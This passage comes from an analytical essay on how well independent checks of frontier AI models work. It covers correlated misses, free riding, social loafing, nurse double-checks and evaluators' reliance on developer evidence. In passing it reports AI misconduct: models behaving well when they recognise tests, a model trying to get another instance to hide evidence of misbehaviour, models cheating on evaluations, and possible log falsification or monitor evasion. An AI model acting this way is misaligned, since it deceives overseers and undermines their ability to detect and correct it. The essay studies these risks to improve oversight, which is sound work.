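The general formula has one more term. Give a checker a score of 1 for each flaw it misses and 0 for each flaw it catches. The average of the first checker's scores is its miss rate, p₁, and the second checker's average is p₂. If you multiply the two scores for each flaw, the product is 1 only when both checkers missed it, so the average product is the probability of a shared miss. Statisticians define covariance as the average product minus the product of the averages. Therefore:

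P(both miss) = p₁ × p₂ + covariance

Correlation, written r, is covariance rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. If each check scores 1 when it misses a flaw and 0 when it catches it, the covariance of the two scores is r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)), where p₁ and p₂ are the miss rates. When both miss rates are 10%, the square root is 0.09. A correlation of 0.3 then adds 0.3 × 0.09 = 0.027 to the 0.01 probability that two independent checks would both miss the flaw, for a total of 3.7%.

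| Correlation between misses | Flaws that both miss | Share of the first checker's misses that the second also misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 19% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 37% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 82% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 100% |

If two checkers each miss 10% of flaws, the first misses 100 out of 1,000. The second would catch 90 of those if the two checkers' misses were independent, but only 63 if their misses had a correlation of 0.3. The second check is still useful, but the pair misses nearly four times as many flaws as multiplying their miss rates predicts. This ratio grows as the checkers improve. If each missed only 1% of flaws, the pair would miss about 31 times as many as predicted at the same correlation. These figures assume that each party works as hard as it would alone, which is not always true.

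### Some flaws are hard for everyone

Two checks can have correlated misses even if neither team copies the other. Software engineers studied this problem in the 1980s because of N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the output most versions agree on. Eckhardt and Lee modelled what happens when the versions fail together in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985).

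When their model is applied to safety checks, each flaw has a difficulty, d, the chance that a randomly chosen checker misses it. Two checkers working separately both miss that flaw with probability d². The rate of shared misses is the average of d² across all flaws, which equals the square of the average d plus the variance of d. The variance is therefore the covariance term in the formula above, and it is zero only if every flaw is equally hard to find.

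For example, suppose that 730 of 1,000 flaws are easy and both checkers catch them all. The other 270 are hard, and each checker misses 37% of them, which is about 100 flaws, or 10% of the total. Both checkers miss 37% of 37% of the hard flaws, which is about 37 flaws, or the 3.7% in the table, even though they have no contact and share no tools. In the extreme case, every flaw is either obvious to both checkers or invisible to both, and the second checker finds nothing the first one missed.

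*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to versions developed by different methods. A flaw can then be hard for one method and easy for another. Suppose the second checker also finds 270 flaws hard, but not the same 270. If the two groups overlap only by chance, about 73 flaws are hard for both checkers, and both miss about 10, as they would if their misses were independent. If the groups don't overlap at all, there are no shared misses. In principle, then, two different methods can have fewer shared misses than independence would predict. This is a reason to choose a second checker whose method has different weaknesses, since working separately does not guarantee that.

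Both models describe the average result for two versions picked at random, and a specific pair may do better or worse (Popov and Strigini, 1998, *Conceptual Models for the Reliability of Diverse Systems*). So the models explain why OpenAI and UK AISI might miss the same flaw, but not how often they would.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to read simulated radar reflections and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. To be accepted, each program had to pass 200 random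 test cases. Knight and Leveson used a different set for each program so that the acceptance test would not filter out the same faults from all of them. They then ran all 27 programs on a million further cases. A program failed a case if any of its 241 results differed from those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst succeeded more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases. Given their individual failure rates, independent failures would have produced only about 127 such cases. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. The distance between the universities did not prevent shared failures. One Virginia program failed in 323 cases, and one Irvine program failed in all of those cases, although chance alone would probably not have produced even one such coincidence.

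Some of the shared faults were simple misunderstandings. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. More than one programmer tested whether three points lay on a straight line but allowed for only one of the two angles that make this true. Knight and Leveson thought these mistakes came from gaps in the programmers' knowledge, not from the specification. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs. They suggest this may be because compilers and ordinary testing catch the unusual mistakes and leave the ones that people tend to share. If so, two checks on a well-tested AI model could be more correlated than two checks on a rough early version.

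Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students criticized the experiment for years. They argued that the student programmers had worked too casually, that the tests were inadequate, and that the program was too small to allow much real diversity. Avizienis believed that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. He and a colleague also pointed to their own experiment, in which only one pair of identical faults appeared among the 82 removed before acceptance.

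In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults is the wrong test, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They found no evidence that their critics had ever tested for independence. They also cited a NASA study of 20 programs from four universities, which reached the same conclusion using a development method close to the one the critics preferred. One of the critics was on the study's team. Knight and Leveson were defending their own work, but the NASA study largely addresses the complaint about casual methods. The complaint about size is harder to dismiss, because all the programs in these experiments were small, and Knight and Leveson did not claim that their result extends to other applications.

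Their reply also contains a point in favour of redundancy. An average program failed in about 700 of every million cases, while groups of three that voted failed in about 40. The extra programs made the system far more reliable, but if the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed in only about one case per million.

Shared misses matter most for rare, severe flaws. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent at very high levels of reliability. So if two checks each miss one flaw in a thousand, it does not follow that only one in a million gets past both.

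### Two lines of evidence for one claim

A release decision usually combines different kinds of evidence, and these can share weaknesses too. In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) modelled an assessor who must judge whether a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses. The assessor has evidence from testing, in which the system completes thousands of cases without a failure, and from formal verification that the program meets its specification.

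Testing relies on an "oracle", the procedure that decides whether an output is correct, and verification relies on the specification. Either can be wrong, and their errors are likely to be linked, because someone who misunderstood what the system should do could easily build the same mistake into both.

In one of Littlewood and Wright's examples, either line of evidence alone leaves the assessor with 12% doubt about the claim. Multiplying the two doubts would give about 1.4%, but their model gives 4.5% when both lines are combined. The second line removes almost two thirds of the doubt but leaves about three times as much as multiplication would.

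They also found that a successful verification can make the assessor less confident. In one case, 10,006 tests without a failure raise the assessor's confidence from 80% to 99.96%, and a successful verification then lowers it to 96.7%. The assessor believes that perfect programs are rare, so a program would seldom pass verification against a correct specification. But under the model's assumptions, every program passes against an incorrect one. Passing is therefore a sign that the specification may be wrong, and the assessor's doubt about it rises from 0.04% to 3.7%.

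Littlewood and Wright needed rather extreme numbers to produce this result, and they don't claim that real experts would hold such beliefs. But the reasoning also applies to AI evaluations, because a perfectly clean result can mean that the grader is broken, as in the PyPI case, where the monitors accepted what Mythos 5 said.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines part of a safety case that deals with the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, in which every claim must hold for the conclusion to follow. The paper finds that high confidence is very hard to reach with this structure and suggests that several diverse sub-arguments might do better. Littlewood and Wright's model gives some support to that idea, provided the sub-arguments don't depend on the same doubtful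 assumption.

### Where AI evaluators overlap

AI developers and external evaluators often share test questions, as OpenAI and SecureBio did for virology. If those questions measure book knowledge instead of laboratory skill, both results are misleading in the same way. A shared benchmark is much like the shared specification in N-version programming, where teams independently write versions of the same program. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) notes that earlier research found ambiguities and omissions in specifications to be an important source of faults shared between versions.

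A developer and an external evaluator may also share tools. Each of Irregular's four customers could make the same assumption about its test environment, so the four customers did not amount to four separate checks of it.

A less visible overlap arises when both parties use the same AI model to grade answers or read transcripts. Their staff may be entirely separate, but if the model misclassifies a certain kind of behaviour, both parties will miss it. Using a different model as the second grader probably helps, but language models make similar mistakes surprisingly often.

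*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice benchmarks and found that when two models were both wrong, they often chose the same answer. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. That pair is an outlier, but the study also found that the errors of more accurate models tend to be more correlated. An evaluator who replaces a weak grader with a strong one may therefore miss fewer flaws overall, but the other party's grader may also miss a larger share of those that remain.

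*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, and stayed about as high after the researchers removed questions whose answers may have leaked into the training data. The paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research, so the comparison is rough. Some correlation is also expected in any group of forecasters, because a surprising event will make them all wrong in the same direction. The figures can't go straight into the table above, since an error in a forecast is not the same as a missed flaw. Still, they are a reason to doubt that models from three companies would act as three independent graders.

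Results from a test of legal knowledge are more mixed. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. The paper attributes this to correlated errors, although weaker models in the group could also have made the vote less accurate. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. A safety evaluator doesn't have to follow the majority, and could treat a single dissenting grader as a reason to investigate. This would catch more flaws than voting, but also raise many more false alarms. All 15 models failed on the remaining 1.6% of questions. If each had failed half the questions at random, all 15 would have failed on only about 0.003%.

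Separate checks can also miss the same flaw when a model recognises that it is being tested. If the model behaves well whenever it suspects an evaluation, the flaw is extremely hard to find with any test it can recognise, so a third or fourth evaluator using similar scenarios would add little. Apollo's caution about Astra's low rate of falsified data is sensible for this reason, and a second low rate from another recognisable test would deserve much the same caution. Evidence from real use could help more, but the developer holds most of it after release.

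### What IEEE means by independence

IEEE 1012 is a standard for checking software, published by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). The 2004 edition defined an outside verifier's independence in terms of technical work, management and money (IEEE, 2005). IEEE has since issued a newer edition (IEEE, 2025). The table pairs each 2004 requirement with the kinds of shared miss it could prevent.

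| Independence | What IEEE requires | Shared misses it removes | Shared misses it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Staff who did not build the system form their own understanding of the problem and use their own tools | Those caused by the developer's assumptions or by a faulty shared tool | Flaws that are hard for everyone; gaps in common training; models that recognise tests |
| Managerial | The verifier chooses what to test, how and when, and reports without needing approval | Those caused by a developer steering both checks away from the same area | Honest mistakes that both parties make; faults in shared tools |
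| Financial | An organisation independent of the developer controls the verifier's budget | Those caused by a developer cutting short both checks to save money | Flaws that neither party would find with more money |

IEEE allows a verifier to share some of the developer's tools when a separate version would cost too much. The verifier must then test the shared tools to make sure they don't hide errors, unless they are off-the-shelf products with a long history of use. An equivalent rule for AI evaluations would have required someone to test Irregular's environment before relying on it.

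The standard also recognises that independence has drawbacks. In its "classical" form, a separate organisation has all three kinds of independence, and regulations generally require this where a failure could kill people. In the "integrated" form, the verifier keeps its own management and budget but works alongside the developers, which gives it less technical independence but faster feedback. "Internal" verification uses the developer's own staff, who know the system well but face pressure from colleagues and may share the assumptions that hid the error. IEEE's "embedded" form, the least independent, also uses the developer's staff. An embedded assessment of an AI developer, however, is done by outsiders who get employee-like access to its systems, staff and documents, which is closer to IEEE's integrated form.

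Few AI evaluators seem to meet all three requirements for independence. Irregular's customers are the developers whose models it tests, so its financial independence is doubtful. UK AISI is publicly funded, but the GPT-5.5 case showed that this does not give it control over what it can test. Technical independence is also limited when an evaluator has to work from the developer's data.

Even full independence would not remove the correlation that Eckhardt and Lee described. Knight and Leveson's students worked alone, some of them 3,000 miles apart, and still made some of the same mistakes. A developer or regulator that wants fewer shared misses therefore has to ask for a different method as well as independence. UK AISI's separate management and budget may have helped it catch what OpenAI's bait experiment missed, but the different design of its test probably mattered more.

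## How knowing about a second checker changes the effort each one makes

A second check with a different method can catch what the first one missed, but only if somebody does it properly. A party that knows someone else is testing the same property has a reason to test it less carefully, or not at all, because it benefits from the other party's work either way. Economists call this free riding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes cases where some people produce a shared benefit and others enjoy it without contributing from cases where everyone leaves the work to someone else and nobody produces it.

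### Varian's model

In *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004), the economist Hal Varian studied computer systems whose reliability depends on several people's efforts. He compares them to city walls. If all the builders strengthen the same wall, their efforts add up. If attackers can climb over the lowest point, only the least effort counts. If the city has several walls, one behind another, only the highest matters. Varian calls this last case "best shot", and it is the closest of the three to a pair of safety checks in which one success is enough.

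In his model, each party gains v if the system works, and each unit of effort costs it c. P(x) is the probability that the system works given effort x, and P′(x) is the extra reliability from one more unit. A party adds effort as long as one more unit brings it more than it costs, so it stops where v × P′(x) = c. The party with the highest ratio of v to c wants the most reliability. Once it has done its work, adding more would cost each of the others more than they would gain, so they contribute nothing.

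The party that does the work does too little of it, because it considers only its own gain. To get the best result for both parties, it would continue until the combined benefit of a little more work equaled its cost, or (v₁ + v₂) × P′(x) = c. The work may also fall to the party with higher costs. A developer with a lot to lose might run its own virology tests even though an outside laboratory could run them for half the price.

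Dividing the safety properties between developers and external evaluators doesn't remove the incentive problem. If one failed property is enough to cause harm, the situation is closer to that of a wall that protects only as well as its lowest point. Varian finds that no party then gains by being more careful than the least careful one, so reliability depends on the party with the lowest benefit-cost ratio.

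### A worked example

Varian doesn't give a numerical example, but a simplified version of the model, in which each party either checks or doesn't, shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a developer and an external evaluator can each run a check that catches 80% of flaws and costs 6 units. If neither checks, each bears the full expected loss of 10 units. The table shows each party's total cost, which is the cost of any check it runs plus its expected loss from missed flaws.

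| | Evaluator checks | Evaluator does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Developer checks | 6.4 each | Developer 8, evaluator 2 |
| Developer does not check | Developer 2, evaluator 8 | 10 each |

If the evaluator doesn't check, it is worth it for the developer to spend 6 on a check that cuts its expected loss from 10 to 2. If the evaluator does check, the developer's expected loss is already 2, and a second check would only reduce it to 0.4, a saving of 1.6 that doesn't justify spending 6. The same holds for the evaluator, so each party wants to check only if the other does not.

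Game theorists look for equilibria, which are combinations of plans where neither party can do better by changing its own. This game has three. In two of them, one party always checks and the other never does, which works well if both know who is who. In the remaining one, neither knows who will check, and each checks with the same probability, p. Checking saves a party 8 if the other skips and 1.6 if the other checks, so the party is indifferent when

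8 × (1 − p) + 1.6 × p = 6

which gives p = 0.3125. Each party then catches any given flaw with probability 0.3125 × 0.8 = 0.25 and fails to catch it with probability 0.75. Both fail with probability 0.75², so 56% of flaws escape. Most of these escape because nobody checks at all, which happens 47% of the time.

One named checker would let only 20% of flaws through, and two parties both required to check would let 4% through. Adding a second party without deciding who checks therefore lets through nearly three times as many flaws as one named checker would. Both parties are also worse off than if both were required to check, since each expects to lose 7.5 instead of 6.4.

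Naming one checker still gives the two of them the lowest combined cost, at 10 against 12.8 for two bound checkers, because the second check costs 6 and saves them only 3.2. The second check becomes worthwhile if the rest of the public also stands to lose enough from the flaws, which in this example means more than 17.5. A second check on a model that could help someone build a weapon may therefore be worth paying for even if neither the developer nor the evaluator would choose to pay for it.

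### When checking is cheap

The undirected pair does much better when checks cost less. With these numbers, the share of flaws that go undetected is (cost ÷ 8)² for costs between 1.6 and 8. Below 1.6, both parties always check, and above 8, neither does.

| Cost of a check | Chance that each party checks | Escape an undirected pair | Escape one named checker | Escape two bound checkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
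| 1 | 100% | 4% | 20% | 4% |
| 2 | 94% | 6% | 20% | 4% |
| 4 | 63% | 25% | 20% | 4% |
| 6 | 31% | 56% | 20% | 4% |
| 8 | 0% | 100% | 20% | 4% |

At a cost of 2, the undirected pair misses only 6% of flaws and does much better than the single named checker. The two arrangements do equally well at a cost of about 3.6. So free riding is mostly a problem for expensive checks, such as weeks of expert attacks on a model's safeguards.

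This also makes free riding a poor explanation for the open connection at Irregular, because the connection was so easy to test. There was a misunderstanding, but nobody has proved that either company shirked.

The theoretical paper *Redundancy and Reliability* argues that adding redundancy can make a system less reliable because of free riding, and the example shows the same effect. With three undirected parties and a cost of 6, each checks only about 17% of the time, and 65% of flaws escape, compared with 56% for two parties. Even at a cost of 2, adding a third party doubles the share of flaws that escape, from about 6% to 12.5%.

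It helps if one party can see what the other has done. If the developer moves first and visibly skips the check, the evaluator will find it worthwhile to check alone, and only 20% of flaws escape. But Varian warns that taking turns lets whoever goes first leave the work to a party that cares less about reliability. He advises having the party with the lower benefit-cost ratio go first.

### What the example assumes

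The result depends heavily on each party bearing its loss in full. If each bears only half, a lone check saves the party making it at most 4, so at a cost of 6 nobody checks and every flaw escapes. Each party would check at that cost only if it bore more than three quarters of its loss. At a cost of 2, bearing half the loss instead of all of it raises the escape rate from 6% to 25%, which is again worse than having one named checker.

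Unequal shares of the losses can do less damage than equally small ones. Suppose the developer bears its whole loss and the evaluator bears half of its own. If checking costs 6, the evaluator never checks, the developer knows this and always checks, and 20% escape. A similar imbalance may be common, since a flawed model can bring a developer lawsuits and lost customers, while an outside tester mainly risks its reputation. Varian shows that, when efforts add up, the incentive could be corrected by fining the party that can prevent failures at the lowest cost an amount equal to the other parties' losses.

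The example also assumes that the two parties' misses are independent. If they had a correlation of 0.3, as in the formula for shared misses, two bound checkers would let about 9% through instead of 4%. The example treats the game as a single encounter between parties who know the costs and care only about their own. In practice, developers and evaluators meet again with every new model, so they can form habits about who does what, and many of their staff presumably care about safety for its own sake. The 56% figure is therefore not a serious forecast, but the value of a second checker still depends on what each party believes the other will do.

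### People who watch a machine in pairs

People also put less effort into a shared task than into one they do alone, which psychologists call "social loafing." Unlike the parties in the example, they can do this without calculating anything or even noticing.

*Two heads are (not) better than one*, a research summary by the consultancy HRpepper, reports that Domeinski, Wagner, Schöbel and Manzey found in 2007 that people monitored a technical system better alone than in teams of two. It also cites earlier work by Skitka and colleagues, in which pairs monitoring automated equipment did no better than individuals.

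Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013) had 46 people carry out three tasks modelled on the work of chemical plant operators, including monitoring an automated process. Some worked alone, some shared the monitoring with a partner, and some shared it and received feedback. The researchers found social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a shared task. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, ran a similar experiment with 36 people. Those with a partner cross-checked the automation less often, and the pair's total number of checks did not differ significantly from that of one person working alone. With a sample of 36, though, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from adding a second person.

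The clearest figures come from *Redundant Automation Monitoring*. People who worked with a partner and did not expect individual feedback made fewer cross-checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even with their results combined, these pairs did no better than one person working alone. When people with partners expected feedback on their own performance, each monitored about as well as someone working alone, and the pairs found more failures.

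A 25% loss nearly cancels the benefit of a second person. Someone who catches 80% of flaws alone would catch 60% with a partner. If their misses were independent, two such people would together miss 16% of flaws, compared with 20% for one person at full effort and 4% for two. In the experiment, pairs did not achieve even that small gain, perhaps because both people tended to miss the same failures.

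In *Social Loafing and Social Compensation* (1991), the psychologists Kipling Williams and Steven Karau found that people worked harder in a group than alone when they expected a partner to do badly and considered the task meaningful. Varian's model would predict much the same, since a party that expects nothing from the other has a strong reason to do the work itself. An evaluator that thinks poorly of a developer's testing may therefore be more thorough than one that thinks highly of it.

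### Nurses who check each other's medicines

Hospitals provide evidence from real work. Many require two nurses to check a medicine before one of them gives it to a patient. In an independent double-check, each nurse verifies details such as the drug and the dose without hearing the other's answer. In a "primed" double-check, one nurse tells the other what to expect, for example by naming the drug, which makes the second nurse more likely to find what the first one described.

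Johanna Westbrook, a health researcher at Macquarie University in Australia, has led two of the largest studies of double-checking. She summarises them in *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (2026), an opinion piece arguing for an end to mandatory double-checks. In one study, observers followed 298 nurses in a children's hospital as they gave more than 5,100 doses. Hospital policy required independent double-checks for nearly 70% of the doses. Nurses checked about 1% of these independently and made primed checks on 93%.

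Where the policy required a double-check, the observers found 72 errors per 100 double-checked doses and 71 per 100 doses where nurses skipped or cut short the check. The second group had only 231 doses, so the comparison can't rule out a moderate benefit. Where double-checking was optional, errors were less common when nurses chose to do it (29 per 100 doses against 37). A check may work better when a nurse wants one, or the nurses who asked for a second opinion may already have been more careful. The study included too few independent checks to show much about them.

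Westbrook and her colleagues therefore ran a simulation in which 82 nurses checked for planted errors. Each nurse worked both alone and in a pair, and this time the pairs checked independently. Nurses caught 66% of the errors alone, and pairs caught 78%. If the two nurses' misses had been independent, pairs would have caught 89%, so adding a second nurse produced about half the expected gain.

Some of the shortfall could come from errors that were hard for everyone, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. To isolate loafing, the researchers compared nurses working alone with nurses working as the first checker in a pair, before the partner had contributed anything. Westbrook reports that nurses were 10% less likely to detect an error when working in pairs. This figure seems to describe the individual nurse; pairs as a whole caught more errors than single nurses did.

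The average also combines two groups of nurses with very different results. Nurses with less than five years' experience caught 73% of errors alone and 67% in pairs, a difference that was not statistically significant. They also showed the most loafing, with a detection rate 26% higher alone than as first checker. Experienced nurses went from 63% alone to 83% in pairs, close to the 86% that two independent checks at full effort would give. The loafing figures don't show why junior nurses found less as first checkers, so they don't establish that junior nurses deferred to senior ones.

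### What the reviews conclude

Other studies of double-checking disagree, partly because many of them are weak. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Westbrook and colleagues, 2019) found 13 studies up to 2018 and rated three as good. Only two of the three compared error rates. One observed 1,058 doses in a Finnish hospital and found that the odds of an error were 56% lower with a double-check.

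The other was a simulation by Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check*. They randomly assigned 43 pairs of nurses to give either a drug that required a double-check or one that did not, and planted a wrong dose and a wrong drug. With a double-check, 33% of nurses caught the wrong dose and all of them caught the wrong drug, compared with 9% and 54% without one. The differences are large, but the two groups handled different drugs, and nurses may be warier of insulin, the drug that required the double-check. Most nurses also missed the wrong dose even with a double-check.

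A much larger trial on three geriatric wards covered 129,234 doses. Koyama and colleagues report that it found 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with double-checks and 2.98 without, about 29% fewer. The trial relied partly on staff reporting their own mistakes, which undercounts errors, and errors fell on all three wards during the study with or without double-checks. Koyama and colleagues concluded that the evidence did not show a reliable benefit.

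The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a non-profit that advises hospitals, disputed this. In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them Judiciously*, published by the patient-safety organisation ECRI, it agreed that good studies were scarce but defended selective use of independent checks. It cited one study in which independent checks caught 95% of planted errors regardless of workload, and a review of errors in anaesthesia that put the detection rate at 58%. High detection rates show that a second checker can find errors, but they don't settle the dispute about loafing, which is about whether the first checker still works as hard as before.

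The strongest evidence for dropping mandatory double-checks comes from a children's intensive care unit in the United States. Westbrook reports that errors, deaths and lengths of stay did not rise after the unit stopped requiring double-checks for high-risk medicines, based on data covering 4,417 children over 40 months. The second check may have added nothing, or nurses may have taken more care when checking alone. Either explanation would count against the requirement, but only the second would be the compensation that the free-riding model predicts.

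People also neglect second checks for reasons other than free riding. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies and attributed most skipped checks to working conditions, such as interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse. Health professionals interviewed for *Double checking medicines* also mentioned a lack of time, along with deference to authority, a reduced sense of responsibility, and checks that had become automatic. Similarly, an evaluator with 48 hours to test a model may well skip something for lack of time, without thinking about the developer's tests. Making someone more accountable won't help if they don't have time to do the work.

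### Sagan's case against adding safeguards

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued more broadly in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that hiring more guards might not make nuclear sites safer, for three reasons. One is the shirking described above. Another is that an added safeguard can itself cause the disaster, since any new guard might help a thief. If each guard had a 1% chance of being corrupt, ten guards would bring the chance of at least one corrupt guard to nearly 10%. Finally, people who feel better protected may take greater risks, which can cancel out the added safety or even leave them less safe than before.

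All three effects have counterparts in AI evaluation. Each extra tester adds a possible leak, and a developer that expects an outside check might shorten its own testing or release a more capable model sooner. The last effect would be hard to notice because both checks would still appear in the system card.

Researchers who study unusually reliable organisations are more optimistic about redundancy. Todd La Porte and his colleagues observed aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and considered overlapping checks important to avoiding accidents there. But these organisations also train constantly and watch individual performance closely, so their success doesn't show that a second checker helps without those conditions.

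In Knight and Leveson's software experiment, groups of three programs that voted failed far less often than single programs, although their failures were correlated. A program runs the same way whether or not others are running, so the experiment shows what redundancy achieves when effort stays constant. Sagan's argument is a persuasive warning that extra safeguards can backfire, but it doesn't establish that they usually do. The feedback result in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* suggests that shirking, at least, depends on how people share the work.

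### AI evaluators

None of these studies measured whether AI evaluators put in less effort when they know someone else is checking. It is unclear whether anyone has, so any estimate of the effect's size in AI evaluation is a guess.

An experiment with robots comes somewhat closer, since evaluators increasingly share their work with automated graders. *Lean back or lean in?* (2023) tested for social loafing among people inspecting products for defects alongside a robot. According to the British Psychological Society, those with a robot partner searched less attentively than those who worked alone, even though they believed they had taken responsibility for the task. The researchers suggest that these participants looked at the information without really processing it. If evaluators do the same with transcripts that a model has already graded, asking them how carefully they read won't reveal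 it. But the experiment lasted only one session, and people who work with the same tool for months may learn when to distrust it.

Outside evaluators may loaf less than nurses because finding flaws is their main job, while nurses fit their checks around other work. System cards also often print an evaluator's name next to its result, which resembles the individual feedback that made pairs effective in the monitoring experiment. But readers can learn little about effort from a published result, because a careful search that finds nothing looks much like a careless one.

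Measuring the effect directly would not be difficult. A researcher could give evaluators the same transcripts with planted flaws, tell a random half of the evaluators that another team was also reviewing the transcripts, and compare how many flaws each group found.

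## When an outside finding rests on the developer's own evidence

Even a diligent evaluator relies on the developer for much of its evidence. The developer keeps the logs, decides which ones to hand over, and answers the evaluator's questions. An outside organisation's finding can therefore depend on facts that nobody outside the company has checked.

### From the system to the published finding

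Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether an AI agent attacked another company's servers last month. The evaluator can't observe past events, so it has to rely on the developer's record, such as transcripts of the agent's reasoning and commands. The full record may be enormous and contain trade secrets, so the developer selects an extract. The evaluator draws a conclusion from the extract, and then either the evaluator or the developer summarises that conclusion for the public.

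Something can go wrong at every step. Logging software can lose part of the record, and an agent can falsify it. An extract can mislead even if the developer selects it honestly, because any search for relevant material depends on what the searcher already thinks happened. The evaluator can misread the extract, and the summary can overstate the evaluator's findings. Care at a later step rarely corrects an earlier error, since an evaluator who reads a falsified transcript closely only becomes more confident in the wrong conclusion.

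It helps to ask whether the evaluator observed each claim, recomputed it, or was told it. A mechanic who drives a used car has observed that the brakes work. If she uses the garage's brake pad measurements to work out how many miles the pads have left, she has recomputed the garage's estimate. She would catch an arithmetic mistake but not a faulty gauge. If she writes down that the brake fluid was changed because the garage says so, she has only been told.

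An evaluator's concern can rest on both its own observations and the developer's evidence. In June 2026, METR (2026) raised the possibility that further training could teach OpenAI's models to evade monitoring without making them behave better. METR had observed that GPT-5.6 Sol was often aware of its situation and reasoned about being evaluated, but it knew from OpenAI's reports that the model had tried to get another instance to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR wrote that ordinary testing before release could not settle the question, because doing so would require deep access to OpenAI's internal systems.

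### What METR tested and what developers told it

In 2025, METR assessed whether GPT-5 could cause a catastrophe by speeding up AI research, replicating itself out of human control, or sabotaging its developer's work. METR could test the model, and a completed task would show that the model could do that task. But a model can also fail a task it is able to do, because the tester missed the right tools or prompts or because the model held back. Concluding that a model is not dangerous therefore requires some reason to dismiss those explanations.

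OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" for METR because it was in the best position to know the answers. In the report on a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR wrote that many of its robustness checks relied on specific assurances from OpenAI, including that METR had not missed any tools or techniques that would bring out more of the model's ability.

A written assurance is better than silence because someone at OpenAI has to make a statement that could later prove false. Without a checklist, the company could just not mention a better technique. But METR can't verify the assurance with more testing, because it can't try a technique it doesn't know about. If the assurance were wrong, METR could run every test correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion.

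Readers can't judge the GPT-5 assurances themselves. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. METR said this condition applied to no other report on its website at the time. In an online comment answering readers' questions, Lucas Sato wrote that the published version left out details and specific wording of the checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He said none of this affected the conclusions. But a checklist's wording can matter a lot. For example, "We know of no better technique" is a much weaker assurance than "we spent a month looking for one and found nothing."

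OpenAI again required approval of the text for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) lists what it received that time: the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning, a setup guide, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. The raw reasoning is especially useful because it lets METR observe things that OpenAI would otherwise have to tell it. METR (2025) had earlier used simple monitoring of models' reasoning to find and catalogue cases where the models cheated on its tests.

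METR reviewed Amazon's model Nova Premier mostly by rechecking Amazon's own test results. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) describes how Amazon tested whether the model could automate AI research and then gave METR logs that Amazon considered representative. METR got the full transcripts for six tasks, re-scored the model's work by hand, and confirmed that every solution either failed or fell well short of the reference solution. This would have exposed a faulty grading program, but not a poor choice of tasks or a badly configured test.

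METR also read logs from simulated research scenarios and found no early signs of sabotage or deception. But it noticed from the logs that Amazon's safety filters had been active, which weakened this evidence. Only another test could fix that, so METR recommended repeating some of the trials with the filters off.

Krishna and colleagues, who work for Amazon, write that external reviewers agree Nova Premier "remains safe for public release", but the external conclusions they report are narrower. METR judged that the model had not crossed Amazon's threshold for automating AI research. Nemesys Insights, which examined biological risk, had experts score the model's responses to 120 prompts. The model answered 78 directly, including 44 that the experts thought it definitely should not have answered. Nemesys concluded that the model routinely showed a capability that was necessary but not sufficient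 for crossing the threshold for that risk. For cyberattacks, the paper describes human testing only by Amazon's own teams. The reviewers may have told Amazon more than the paper reports, but their reported findings don't amount to a general judgment that the release was safe.

| Model | What METR tested or recomputed | What METR took on trust |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Its own tests of the model | OpenAI's answers to the assurance checklist |
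| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Performance on METR's software tasks | That METR had missed no important tools or techniques |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Its own tests, with access to raw reasoning | OpenAI's questionnaire answers and incident reports |
| Nova Premier | Scores for the model's work on six tasks | That Amazon ran the tests properly and chose representative logs |

### Six days at OpenAI

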